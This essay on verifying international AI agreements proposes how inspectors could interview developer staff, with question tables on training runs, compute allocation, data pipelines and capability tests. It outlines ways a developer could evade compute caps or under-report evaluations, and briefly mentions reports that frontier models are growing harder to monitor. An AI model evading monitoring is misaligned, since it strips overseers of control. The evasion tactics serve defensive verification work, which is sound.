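The inspected state will want an observer at interviews. There is precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview plant staff in the presence of the inspected state's representatives. An observer would deter inspectors from seeking secrets, but would also deter employees from admitting anything that contradicts their employer. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree in advance on what inspectors may ask or tell an employee. The employer could then learn from its staff if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets, without needing an observer in the room.

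It also allows the employer to debrief everyone who comes back and prepare later interviewees for the same questions. Inspectors can reduce this risk by holding interviews close together. With five rooms, they could complete 30 one-hour interviews in six hours.

The interview location matters because the employer or the state may be able to monitor staff elsewhere. Encryption does not protect a message if a camera records the keyboard or the computer has a backdoor. Baker and colleagues therefore propose meeting in person in a building that the inspectors physically secure, perhaps a small office near the developer's. The agreement would require the developer to send a range of relevant employees there periodically.

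All interviews should last the same length of time. If most took 20 minutes and one took two hours, the employer would know whom to question. Inspectors could set the length at an hour and let people with little to say read until the time is up. Follow-up interviews create the same problem because they suggest that the first one was interesting. Inspectors could recall several other people, chosen at random, at the same time.

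An employee may need a lawyer, since she could reveal a trade secret or incriminate herself. But if her employer pays the lawyer, she may reasonably assume that the employer will hear what she said. The parties could instead approve a list of independent lawyers who owe a duty of confidentiality only to the employee, and assign one to every interviewee so that no one attracts attention by asking for one.

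Interviews under an agreement between the United States and China would often need an interpreter too. An interpreter from the inspected state might soften an answer or report it to their government, so the inspectors should bring their own and agree on the meaning of technical terms beforehand. The word "run" could mean one launch of a program or a whole month of training with several restarts. An engineer who counts five runs where the declaration lists one may be using the word differently.

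AI researchers have already accepted recorded interviews in easier circumstances. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with researchers from frontier companies and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. The interviewers explained how they would protect anonymity, obtained verbal consent and recorded the conversations on Google Meet. Some staff will therefore talk for up to an hour about automation, risk and regulation, but this is little evidence of whether they would discuss their employer's violations with a foreign official. Inspectors could hardly use Google Meet, since Google is one of the developers they would be inspecting.

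A recording would help settle disputes about what an employee said and let a second interpreter check the translation, but it would be dangerous evidence against her if it leaked. Inspectors might keep recordings only inside the secured building, delete them after an agreed period, and have each employee correct a short written note of the answers relevant to the declaration.

Protection from reprisal has to continue after the inspectors leave. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblowers might need asylum or refugee status, which only a willing state can grant. Inspectors could also ask to meet some earlier interviewees on every later visit, again chosen partly by lot. If an engineer had since lost her job or could not be found, the inspected party would have to explain why.

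Money may persuade some people to speak. Baker and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines to which their information contributed and reported awards of $600 million in 2023. Since rewards also encourage false accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone independently confirms the allegation. The commission can collect fines from companies under American law, but an AI inspectorate without the power to fine states would need another source of money for rewards.

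### Protecting secrets

Employees could confirm or contradict a declaration without describing their work to the inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose a procedure with a supervised personal computer:

1. The developer loads the computer with information such as training code and the allocation of chips across projects. Model weights usually need a larger machine, so they stay where they are.
2. An employee reads the declarations that concern her own work. A representative of the developer and an inspector are both in the room, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard.
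3. The developer's representative makes sure that nobody uses the computer for anything else.
4. The inspector receives a commitment hash, a short code computed from the file that reveals later changes without revealing the contents. Inspectors compare it with the hash of the declaration that the developer made elsewhere.

Comparing hashes prevents the developer from showing its engineer a true account while submitting a false one to the inspectors' other tests. If the engineer's file listed 12,000 chips for her run and the official declaration listed 8,192, the two files would produce different hashes, and the inspector would know that they differed without reading either. However, if a file contained only the number of chips, an inspector could hash every plausible number until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, as long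 as it uses the same random number for both copies and keeps it secret.

The employee would then tell the inspector whether the declaration matched what she knew, perhaps in a single word, without revealing the developer's code. But she has to trust that nobody else can see her screen, and both sides would need to examine the computer and the room beforehand. She can also judge only what she reads, so an engineer who checks an accurate description of her own run will confirm it even if the cluster was also running an undeclared job. To notice that job, she might have to see the whole allocation of chips, which a developer could refuse to show her for ordinary commercial reasons.

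Spoken answers need limits too. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees describe a potential violation in general terms and say where to investigate, while forbidding them to transfer models, data or code outside a system that protects confidentiality. An engineer could then report that a February run had been left out and that the scheduling records would show it, but she could not bring the training code to the meeting.

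A narrow scope protects secrets but makes unexpected findings less likely. Suppose it halved the assumed chance of a revelation from 10% to 5%. In the sampling example where 20 of the 300 staff know about the violation, 30 interviews would then succeed about 10% of the time instead of 18%, and inspectors would need about 60 interviews to make up the difference. More interviews can't compensate if the agreed questions never touch on the violation.

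Inspectors could keep some of the benefit by asking broad questions but restricting the answers. They could ask every employee whether she had done any work in the past quarter that the declaration didn't cover, and allow only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". A "yes" would lead to a fixed set of further questions about dates, sites and the number of chips, but not about the model's design or training data. The inspected party would know these questions in advance, but not which employee might answer "yes". Some violations would still not fit the questions, so employees would need to be able to add a few sentences of explanation.

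### What outsiders can already demand of developers

Existing arrangements give outsiders some information about frontier developers, but no public account of them describes an enforceable right to question staff. The European Commission has the strongest legal position. Uuk reports that it recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A civil-society letter that Uuk summarises calls on the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if the answers are unsatisfactory. Most inspectors lack such strong sanctions, but the Commission put its questions to the companies, which can choose who prepares the replies.

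The American commitments rest on the companies' consent. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes as part of a self-regulatory framework. The White House set deadlines for it in a statement on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to set up their own monitoring teams by the end of December, the date already promised for the external auditor, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The commitments CNA reports do not mention staff interviews, so each company may be able to settle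 the terms for interviews in its contract with the auditor.

Outside evaluators have not always received the time with a model that they agreed on, so they may also struggle to secure private interviews with the people who built it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the nonprofit SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model and received four. According to a voluntary standard that some evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. No law requires outside evaluations, and the EU's AI Act only recommends that large developers use them.

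*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors should have that access. It lists staff interviews alongside model internals, training processes, compute allocation and governance records, and would give auditors more access where an audit must provide more confidence. It defines four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and the paper describes the lowest as the peak of current practice. A state might deceive inspectors under an international agreement, so they would need the kind of assurance that no auditor can yet provide. Brundage is also one of Baker's co-authors, so the two papers are not wholly independent support for interviewing staff.

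Embedded evaluators come closest to having regular contact with employees. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with what NPR calls "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has expressed interest in a similar arrangement. An embedded evaluator can presumably ask an engineer why she restarted a job. That is useful, but it doesn't oblige the engineer to answer, give her a private place to do so or protect her afterwards. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools, which could make an employee hesitate to tell an evaluator something that would damage Anthropic.

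## Questions about training runs and compute allocation

Inspectors interviewing an employee in private need questions whose answers they can check. The published proposals offer general topics but little wording for the questions. In their paper on emergency preparedness, Wasil and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly. Officials would ask about the most impressive and most worrying capabilities, how far AI is speeding up research, and the company's safety plans and culture. An employee could answer these questions frankly without mentioning the size of a training run. Baker and colleagues come closer to checkable questions by proposing that interviewers could ask employees for facts that should match declarations, as an alternative to having employees check the declarations themselves, but they do not draft the questions.

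The tables below apply that idea to training runs and how computing power is divided. The two questions marked "published" ask employees to check a declaration. The others are invented examples, and no inspector is known to have tried them on AI staff.

### Why ask for dates and numbers

Asking each employee whether the developer complied with the agreement would reveal little, because someone hiding a violation can say yes, and someone who knows nothing about it will say yes too. Answering also requires a legal judgement about the work of hundreds of people. Engineers who trained one model in two runs, each under the compute cap, might sincerely believe they had complied.

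Questions about when a run started, how many chips it used and which weights it continued from require an employee to report only what she saw or did. Inspectors can compare her answers with a log entry, a repair ticket or a colleague's account, whereas a bare "yes" gives them little to compare. If she lies, she has to invent details that fit records she may not have seen. Baker and colleagues expect interviews to expose violations partly through such inconsistencies.

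A developer can prepare its staff for precise questions by having them memorise the dates in its declaration, so inspectors should also ask about details the declaration leaves out, such as who was on call when the run first failed. Honest employees also forget figures. In a hypothetical case where 30 employees each answer five numerical questions and get one answer in ten wrong, inspectors would collect 15 wrong answers even if the developer had done nothing wrong. Inspectors can make these errors less misleading by accepting a range and asking whether the employee remembers the figure, worked it out or heard it from someone else.

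### Training runs

| Question | Best person to ask | Violation it bears on | Record that should agree | What an honest person may not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the run start and end? | Training lead | Understated run size | Start and end times in the chip logs | Exact dates, or when another team finished with the model |
| How many chips did it use, of what type, and did the number change? | Infrastructure engineer | Understated run size | Chip logs and hardware inventory | The exact number, if she only requested "half the cluster" |
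| What interrupted the run, and where did it resume? | On-call engineer | Undeclared job during the gaps | Repair tickets and restart times | Faults on other people's shifts |
| Which checkpoints did you keep, and where? | Engineer who manages storage | Undeclared copy or continuation | Storage listings and file hashes | Copies that other teams made |
| Which weights did the run start from? | Engineer who launched it | Split run | Launch settings | How someone else trained those weights |
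| Why did the run stop when it did? | Research lead | Split run | Original plan and messages from that day | An executive's reasons for stopping it |
| Which runs did you abandon? | Research managers | Undeclared run | Failed jobs and leftover files | Failures in other teams |
| Does this declaration match what you know of the run? (published) | Anyone who worked on it | False declaration | The declaration's commitment hash | Anything outside her own part of the work |

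A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, usually with the other information needed to resume training after a fault. Checkpoints help inspectors reconstruct a run's history. If a developer saved one every few hours for three weeks and then none for five days, the on-call engineer should be able to explain the gap. A later run can also start from a checkpoint, so inspectors should ask both whether one exists and who had access to it.

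Baker and colleagues note that if a developer secretly uses some of a cluster's capacity for other work, the declared workloads will appear unnecessarily slow. After asking about interruptions, an inspector could therefore ask the infrastructure engineer how fast the team expected the run to go and what it did when the run fell short. The engineer might describe two weeks spent fixing slow storage, which should have left messages and code changes. If nobody on the team remembers noticing that a run took twice as long as planned, the inspector should ask why.

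Abandoned runs need their own question because a declaration might list only runs that produced a released model. A failed run also uses chip-hours, may have passed the cap before anyone stopped it, and may have left useful weights. A manager can honestly forget a small failure, but a developer that reports no failed runs in 90 days on 16,384 chips should expect a follow-up question.

### "About three weeks"

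Suppose an inspector asks the training lead how long the large run in the example declaration lasted, without mentioning that the declaration gives 28 days. The lead recalls "about three weeks".

She may be rounding, or she may have left out days when a fault stopped the run. Her part may have ended after three weeks, when another team took over the weights for further training. Or the run may have ended after 21 days, and the developer may have declared 28 to cover a week in which it used 8,192 chips for something else.

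The inspector asks what she remembers about the launch. She says it was the Monday after a company holiday. The inspector asks what went wrong, and she remembers a network fault in the second week that delayed the team by several days before they restarted from a checkpoint. The inspector then asks when the last job that changed those weights finished. She doesn't know, because the reinforcement learning team had the model by then, but she names that team's head and the engineer who was on call during the fault.

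Her answer still differs from the declaration by a week, but the inspector can now compare the launch date with the chip logs, look for the repair ticket that the fault should have, and question two more people. If the on-call engineer says the fault lasted four days, the inspector would need to ask the cluster manager what the chips did during that time.

If the run took three weeks, as the lead remembers, and not the declared 28 days, then either it used less computation than declared or the chips ran at higher utilisation than declared. Chip logs can help distinguish these cases. Pressing the lead to accept 28 days would only replace her memory with the developer's figure.

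### Compute allocation

To account for compute, Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre keep a registry of what its chips did. Questions about allocation help inspectors test whether the registry's labels are true.

Suppose the developer in the example also declares how it used the chip-hours left over from the large run: 3.5 million for reinforcement learning, 12 million for experiments, 10 million for serving users and 4.4 million for idle time and repairs. These figures are invented, but they show how a developer could hide a violation, because the hours labelled "experiments" would be enough for two more runs of the declared size.

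| Question | Best person to ask | Violation it bears on | Record that should agree | What an honest person may not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the chips for this run, and when? | Head of the allocation team | Run without a licence, or outside the normal process | Approval messages and licence date | An agreement between executives |
| How did you divide the chips among pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving users? | Head of the allocation team | Undeclared use under a false label | Chip logs and internal bills | What a team did with its share |
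| Whose work did you move or delay when the run began? | Researchers on other projects | Undeclared run or false start date | Job queues and complaints | Why their work had to wait |
| Which rented or foreign chips did your team use? | Procurement and infrastructure staff | Undeclared cluster | Contracts, invoices and transfers of weights | Where a cloud provider ran the job |
| Does this statement of how you divided the chips match what you know? (published) | Cluster manager | Undeclared use of a known cluster | The declaration's commitment hash | The purpose of a project with a code name |

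Frontier developers disclose little about how they approve requests for chips, so an inspector should first ask each allocation team to describe its process, then pay attention to any run that skipped the usual steps. Under a licensing rule, the approval date also matters because Wasil and colleagues count an unlicensed run of any size as a violation. If an engineer remembers launching the run a week before the licence arrived, the inspector can look for the launch record.

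A large run can displace other people's work, and those people can be useful witnesses, like the engineer in the earlier example whose job sat in a queue for a week. The declared run takes half the cluster, so other teams must have lost chips unless half the cluster was already free. A developer can avoid displacing anyone by using new or rented chips, so if nobody remembers a delay, that is only weak evidence that no large run took place.

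Questions about rented chips should cover any chips the team used, regardless of who owned them or where they were. Researchers may submit jobs through one system without learning which building ran them, but finance staff will know which suppliers sent invoices. The 2023 US executive order on AI required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its existence and location, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even a complete national list of clusters would omit any that a developer rents in a third country.

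Inspectors also need to ask about work unrelated to AI, because the same chips can run scientific simulations. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the claimed work is plausible. For example, a major AI company's claim to have spent $1 billion of computing power on weather simulations should arouse suspicion. An inspector could ask who requested the forecasts and how they used them. A scientist who had really commissioned the work could describe its results, and she probably has no part in model training.

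The rule determines how much detail inspectors need. Baker and colleagues point out that if the agreement limits only model development, inspectors need not verify every declared use of chips for other purposes. They can verify how much computing power went to development and how much to everything else, then examine the development work more closely. An inspector could therefore ask for the total chip-hours spent serving users without asking who those users were.

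### A run split to stay under the limit

Suppose the developer in the earlier split-run example, who trained one model in two jobs of 8e24 FLOP each, then adds 2e24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Each of the three jobs is below the cap, but the final model has received 1.8e25 FLOP.

The most direct way to find out whether a developer split one training run into several is to ask which weights each run started from. The inspector should then ask the same question about the run that produced those weights, and keep going back until she reaches a run that began from random weights. She may have to ask several people, since the engineer who launched the third run may know only the name of the file it loaded. She should also ask why each run stopped and when the team first planned the next one. If the team ordered data for the second run before the first began, the first probably didn't stop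 because of disappointing results. Developers can also have honest reasons to continue training a model, such as better data or a new contract for chips.

Commitment hashes could make the chain easier to check. The developer would declare a hash of the weights at the start and end of every run, and each starting hash would have to match an earlier final one. An unmatched hash would mean the developer had altered the weights between runs or left out a run, and either would need an explanation. The hashes cannot show that the developer loaded the weights it declared, so inspectors would still need logs or a partial repeat of the training.

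Whether the split breaks the agreement depends on how the cap is worded. A cap "per run" might permit it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the EU's AI Act instead applies its threshold of 1e25 FLOP to the "cumulative" computation used to train a model. A cumulative cap would cover the three jobs above, provided that the developer declared the connections between them.

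Models built from the same base have overlapping cumulative totals. If a developer makes five models from one base that took 8e24 FLOP to train, each model's total should include the full 8e24, but the cluster's chip-hours include that computation only once. An inspector who adds up the five totals to estimate how much computation the cluster did would count the base five times and might wrongly accuse the developer of hiding chips.

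Developers can also save computation through model expansion, which means making an existing model larger and training it further instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a saving of 20% to 76%. On those figures, an expanded model trained with 8e24 FLOP could match one trained from scratch with between 1e25 and 3.3e25. Even an accurate total of the computation used would therefore understate the model's likely ability. The inspector should ask whether the model changed size between runs, which an engineer who worked on it would almost certainly remember.

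If a developer instead splits a run across several sites, each site's logs show only part of the computation. Inspectors could ask engineers at each site which other sites their job exchanged updates with. They could check the answers against network traffic, because chips that train together over a distance normally exchange far more data than chips answering users' text requests. If a second company does part of the training, the inspected party's staff may know only that a set of weights left the site. Inspectors would then have to ask who received it.

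### A model improved without a large run

Limits on training computation are based on scaling laws, the observed relationship between the resources used to train a model and its performance. This relationship makes FLOP a useful proxy for capability, but a much less useful one when a developer can improve the model in ways that use less computation.

One such method is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student benefits from the teacher's training, but the teacher's FLOP do not appear in the student's total. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for up to a roughly tenfold compute saving when a developer reuses a model this way. With the full saving, a student trained with 2e24 FLOP could match a model that took 2e25, twice the example cap. Tenfold is an upper figure, and they caution that such estimates come from experiments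 that were not designed to measure savings.

An interviewer could ask which models produced training material for the declared model, who ran them, and roughly what share of the material they supplied. The share matters because an agreement that applied the factor of ten to every student model would treat one that took 5% of its data from a teacher model the same as one that took 90%. The answers should match records of the dataset and, if the teacher belongs to another company, the bills for using it, since it ran on that company's chips.

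With reinforcement learning, whether a model stays under the cap can depend on whether the inference that generates its attempts counts as training. Suppose that pre-training takes 8e24 FLOP, updating the weights takes 1e24, and generating the attempts takes 4e24 (invented figures). Pre-training and the updates total 9e24, which is under the cap. Including the attempts raises the total to 1.3e25, which is over it. Two honest engineers could give different totals because only one of them counted the attempts.

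Inspectors should ask the reinforcement learning team how many chips updated the weights, how many generated attempts at tasks, and how many scored those attempts. They should also ask the allocation team which inference jobs had no outside users. If the developer says that 10 million chip-hours went to serving users but the request records account for only 6 million, the rest could have gone to generating attempts or a teacher model's outputs for training. It could also have gone to staff use, testing, or capacity kept free for busy periods. The people who ran those jobs should be able to say which.

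Even if all of this computation were counted, FLOP would not be a reliable measure of a model's ability. The pre-training run in the example leaves room under the cap for another 2e24 FLOP, a quarter of what it used. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning, or further training on specially chosen data, improved performance by a statistically significant 2% or so once it reached 14.4% of the original training computation. They recommend that American regulators count fine-tuning computation when it exceeds 15% of the original, which in the example would bring the total to only 9.2e24 FLOP. Their result may understate what reinforcement learning can do, because the three model families whose gains they plot were fine-tuned on instructions or mathematical text. Extended reinforcement learning on programming tasks might improve programming ability much more for the same computation.

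A separate limit on training after pre-training would help only if inspectors could add up the compute used in every round. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied a threshold of 3e25 FLOP to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Developers can avoid such a limit the same way they can avoid a cap on runs, by dividing the training into smaller jobs. Inspectors would need to ask what had changed the weights since pre-training, including jobs the team considered too small to call runs.

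A developer can also improve results without changing the weights, by using more computation on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference than the most economical amount usually makes up for about 100 times less training. Questions about training would not reveal this, so an inspector would have to ask how many chips the developer's own researchers use to run the model and how long they let it work on one problem. Scher and Thiergart, whose paper concentrates on pre-training, accept that future agreements may need to focus on inference or post-training instead.

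## Questions about data pipelines and capability results

People who prepare training data can help inspectors estimate the size of a training run without relying on chip records, because the amount of computation depends on how much data the developer fed through the model. They also know which skills the developer was trying to teach the model, and the people who test it know how well it learned them.

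### How a data pipeline works

A data pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw material into training input. Developers publish few details, and their methods differ, but a typical pipeline for a text model has six steps. The quantities below are invented and describe the large run in the example declaration.

1. Engineers collect web pages, books and computer code, while legal and procurement staff license material that isn't freely available. Together they gather 15 trillion tokens of text. A token is the unit of text that a model processes, usually a word or part of one.
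2. Data researchers write filters to remove spam, unreadable pages and anything the developer doesn't want the model to learn, such as instructions for making weapons. This leaves 5 trillion tokens.
3. Data engineers remove duplicates, because the same article may appear on hundreds of sites. This leaves 2.5 trillion.
4. A program converts the text into tokens, which engineers store in files. Researchers decide how to mix the sources and in what order to use them.
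5. Researchers use other models to write synthetic data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. They add 0.8 trillion tokens, bringing the total to 3.3 trillion.
6. The reinforcement learning team builds the tasks and scoring programs for the training that follows pre-training. Outside contractors may write some of them.

Few employees could describe the whole pipeline. An engineer who removes duplicates may not know where the text came from, and a contractor who writes tasks may not know which model will attempt them.

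The questions below are invented examples, like most of those in the previous section.

| Question | Best person to ask | Violation it bears on | Record that should agree | What an honest person may not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the training material come from? | Head of data collection | Forbidden or undeclared source | Download records and licences | Sources that another team added |
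| How many tokens did the run process, and how many were distinct? | Pre-training engineer | Understated run size | Token counts in the training records | The distinct total, if she saw only the running count |
| What did you exclude, and who decided? | Researcher who wrote the filters | Failure to remove restricted material | Filter code and samples of rejected text | What the filters missed |
| What share did other models produce, and with which programs? | Synthetic data team | Undeclared reuse of a stronger model | The generating programs and their output | The origin of text that was already on the web |
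| Which skills did you build reinforcement learning tasks for? | Reinforcement learning team | Training in a restricted skill | Task files and scoring programs | Tasks built for other models |
| Who outside the company wrote tasks or answers? | Procurement staff | Restricted work hidden with a contractor | Contracts and invoices | How the company used the work |
| What data did you add, remove or repeat after the run began? | On-call training engineer | False data declaration | Restart settings and file lists | Changes on other people's shifts |

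The questions about tasks matter most under a rule that limits what developers may teach a model. Suppose a developer declares that it did not train its model in laboratory biology, but an invoice shows that it paid a contractor for 2,000 tasks written by virologists. Staff might say they used the tasks only to test the model, which could be true, since the same task can be used for training or testing. The inspector should therefore ask who had access to the tasks and whether any of the model's attempts at them were used to update its weights. The training settings should list the tasks used at each stage.

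An inspector can ask most of these questions without learning how to copy the model. She needs the number of tokens and the broad categories of data, but not the exact mixture of sources, which a developer may regard as one of its most valuable secrets.

### Estimating FLOP from tokens

A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter (weight) to make its prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or another 4 FLOP per parameter.

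The declared run took 8e24 FLOP. If the model has 400 billion parameters, the run should have processed

8e24 ÷ (6 × 4e11) ≈ 3.3e12 tokens

or about 3.3 trillion, which agrees with the pipeline above. If a pre-training engineer instead remembers 5 trillion, the rule gives 1.2e25 FLOP, which is over the cap of 1e25. The declared chips could have done that much in the declared 28 days if their utilisation had been about 61% instead of 40%.

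The token count is therefore a check on the declared utilisation. The run would reach the cap at about 4.2 trillion tokens, so an answer accurate to within 10% would be enough to test the declaration, but an engineer's recollection of "a few trillion" would not.

The rule can also give badly wrong results for a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the parameters. Suppose the model has 2 trillion parameters in total but uses 400 billion for each token. An inspector who put the total into the formula would get 4e25 FLOP, four times the cap, and might accuse an honest developer. She needs to ask how many parameters each token uses, and the answer should match the model's configuration file.

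The formula also counts every token processed, including repeats. If the data files hold 3.3 trillion distinct tokens and the model goes through them twice, the run takes 1.6e25 FLOP. Counting each token only once would make the run look legal, so the table includes both the number of distinct tokens and the total number processed.

Compute for reinforcement learning has to be calculated separately, because generating an attempt takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with about 6 for updating the weights. In the earlier example, generating attempts took 4e24 FLOP and updating the weights took 1e24. For a 400-billion-parameter model, that means about 5 trillion generated tokens, of which the team used about 0.4 trillion in updates. Applying the factor of six to all the generated tokens would give 1.2e25 FLOP, and applying it only to those used in updates would give 1e24,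 but the true total is 5e24. Inspectors need both token counts, and the team may not have kept a record of the attempts it discarded.

### Committing to a list of data

Before a training run begins, a developer could list every data file with its token count, position in the order and hash, then give inspectors a commitment hash of the whole list. Later, inspectors could pick files at random and examine them in a secure room. If a file's hash matched the one on the list, and the list's hash matched the commitment hash, the developer hadn't changed that file since the run began.

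Whether random checks are enough depends on the rule. Suppose inspectors open 300 of 100,000 files. If 1,000 files contain restricted material, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten do, the chance is about 3%, and the engineer who prepared those files may be the best source of information about them. Similarly, Baker and colleagues say that a rule about 90% of a model's training data falls within the scope of their methods, but a rule about all of it may not, because a developer could break it with a small amount of computation.

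Inspectors would also have to judge what a file contains. Baker and colleagues suggest having the developer show where a random sample came from, for instance by pointing to its position in a large public dataset, asking the third party that supplied it, or producing the program that generated it. Software could also check whether the mix of tokens looks normal for the declared type of data. None of these checks is secure, because someone could hide a message in a public dataset, a supplier could be an accomplice, and a developer could disguise biological sequences as something else. Inspectors could accept only old public datasets, which nobody could have prepared for the current violation, but models trained without recent material would be less useful.

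Commitment hashes cannot show that the list is complete or that the developer used it. The developer might add files during the run, or give inspectors a harmless list and train on something else. A monitor at the data centre's connection to the outside world could catch some of this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring there instead of on individual chips. Inspectors might be able to compare the fingerprints of incoming data with the declared files. But the monitor would miss data generated inside the cluster, including synthetic data and the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, which do not exist when the developer makes its list.

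### Re-running part of the training

Inspectors could also re-run random segments of the training to test whether the developer used the declared data. They would train one checkpoint on the data declared for the next segment. If the declaration is true, the result should closely match the developer's next checkpoint. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds some form of this method, called proof of training, in four of them. It classes the method as an audit that catches false declarations after the fact, when the developer may already have the model.

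Suppose the developer saved enough checkpoints to divide the declared run into 200 equal segments. Each segment would take 4e22 FLOP to repeat. At the utilisation assumed earlier, a trusted facility with 512 of the same chips would need about 54 hours for one segment and 23 days for ten. If ten of the 200 segments were false, testing ten would give inspectors about a 41% chance of finding at least one.

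A developer might also join the records of two different runs and present them as one. The records would be false only at the join, and ten random tests would have a 5% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore also recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment. One such test relies on a model remembering its most recent training data better than older data. If a checkpoint shows no sign of remembering the data the developer says it just processed, something is wrong with the declaration.

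Inspectors could also require the developer to shuffle the data in an order it cannot choose, which would prevent attacks that depend on a carefully arranged sequence. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains. Only a few experiments have tested these defences. A dishonest developer could also submit training code that ignores the data and copies in weights it computed earlier. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the code has the normal structure of a training program, but they acknowledge that new attacks might still succeed.

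When inspectors rerun a segment of training, even honest results do not match exactly, because some hardware behaves slightly randomly. In some experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, but inspectors would need to know how large they normally are for the chips and software used. Staff can help explain mismatches. For example, an engineer might remember that the team lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, by hand on day 12. This is better evidence if she mentions it before she knows which segment the inspectors have chosen than if she offers it after the test has failed.

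All of this needs a facility that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors provide and operate the chips while the inspected party controls what information leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

### Capability results

If an agreement depends on what a model can do, inspectors also need to know which tests the developer ran and what it found. They have a practical reason to ask the developer's researchers, who are often among the first to notice a new capability, as Wasil and colleagues point out in their paper on emergency preparedness. The researchers may notice it while doing other work. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report the results of safety tests, but Wasil and colleagues noted that it did not cover worrying capabilities discovered outside formal tests.

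The questions marked "published" below are the ones they proposed for government interviews. The rest are invented.

| Question | Best person to ask | Violation it bears on | Record that should agree | What an honest person may not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoint did you test, and did training continue afterwards? | Evaluation engineer | Test of a weaker model | Hashes of the tested and released weights | What happened to the model after the test |
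| Who ran the test, and who chose the settings? | Head of evaluations | Deliberately weak test | Job owner and approval messages | Informal instructions from managers |
| What tools, time and number of attempts did you allow? | Evaluation engineer | Understated capability | Settings files and saved results | Better settings that another team found |
| What is the best result anyone here has obtained, including with unreleased models? | Researchers in several teams | Withheld result | Internal score tables and messages | Results from a secret project |
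| Which result surprised you most? | Anyone who uses the models | Undeclared capability | Messages from the day of the discovery | Whether someone later repeated it |
| Which tests did you start but not report? | Head of evaluations | Selective reporting | Job records and unfinished reports | Tests in other teams |
| What are the most impressive capabilities you have seen, and the most concerning for national security? (published) | Researchers in several teams | Undeclared capability | Test results and internal warnings | What an attacker could do with the model |
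| How far does AI speed up your research? (published) | Researchers and their managers | Undeclared progress in automating research | Project plans and completion dates | The effect on the company as a whole |

Answers to the question about unreported tests would be easier to check if the agreement required evaluators to register each test before running it. Without a register, a developer could run a test ten times and report only the lowest score, and the head of evaluations could say the other nine were practice runs.

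Inspectors should ask for examples when a researcher says that AI speeds up her work. Suppose she says it makes her ten times faster. On her last project, writing the code took one day instead of ten, but the experiments still took ten days to run. The whole project took 11 days instead of 20, so it was only about 1.8 times faster. Her answer was true of the programming, but an inspector who applied it to all of the company's research would greatly overestimate the speedup.

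With funding from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation Epoch AI has interviewed AI researchers about their differing predictions for the automation of AI research and how to evaluate the relevant capabilities, according to AISI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Inspectors could adapt the questions about evaluation by asking each researcher which test she would trust to show that a model had reached a forbidden capability. If several researchers name a test that the developer has not reported, inspectors should ask whether anyone has run it.

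### Why capability answers are the hardest to check

Capability results are a difficult case for interviewers, because the records can be genuine and still give the wrong impression.

Capability results depend on how hard the testers try. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on context, the wording of requests and the tools connected to the model. Results also depend on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent, so one evaluator could correctly report 10% and another 65%.

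Suppose a developer declares that its model solved 22 of 100 hacking tasks, but an engineer remembers 40. With 100 tasks, chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. The inspector asks about the settings, and the engineer recalls that her team tested a later checkpoint, gave it a debugging tool and counted the best of five attempts. The settings files could confirm all of this, but the agreement has to specify which score the developer should declare, for example the highest that anyone at the company has obtained.

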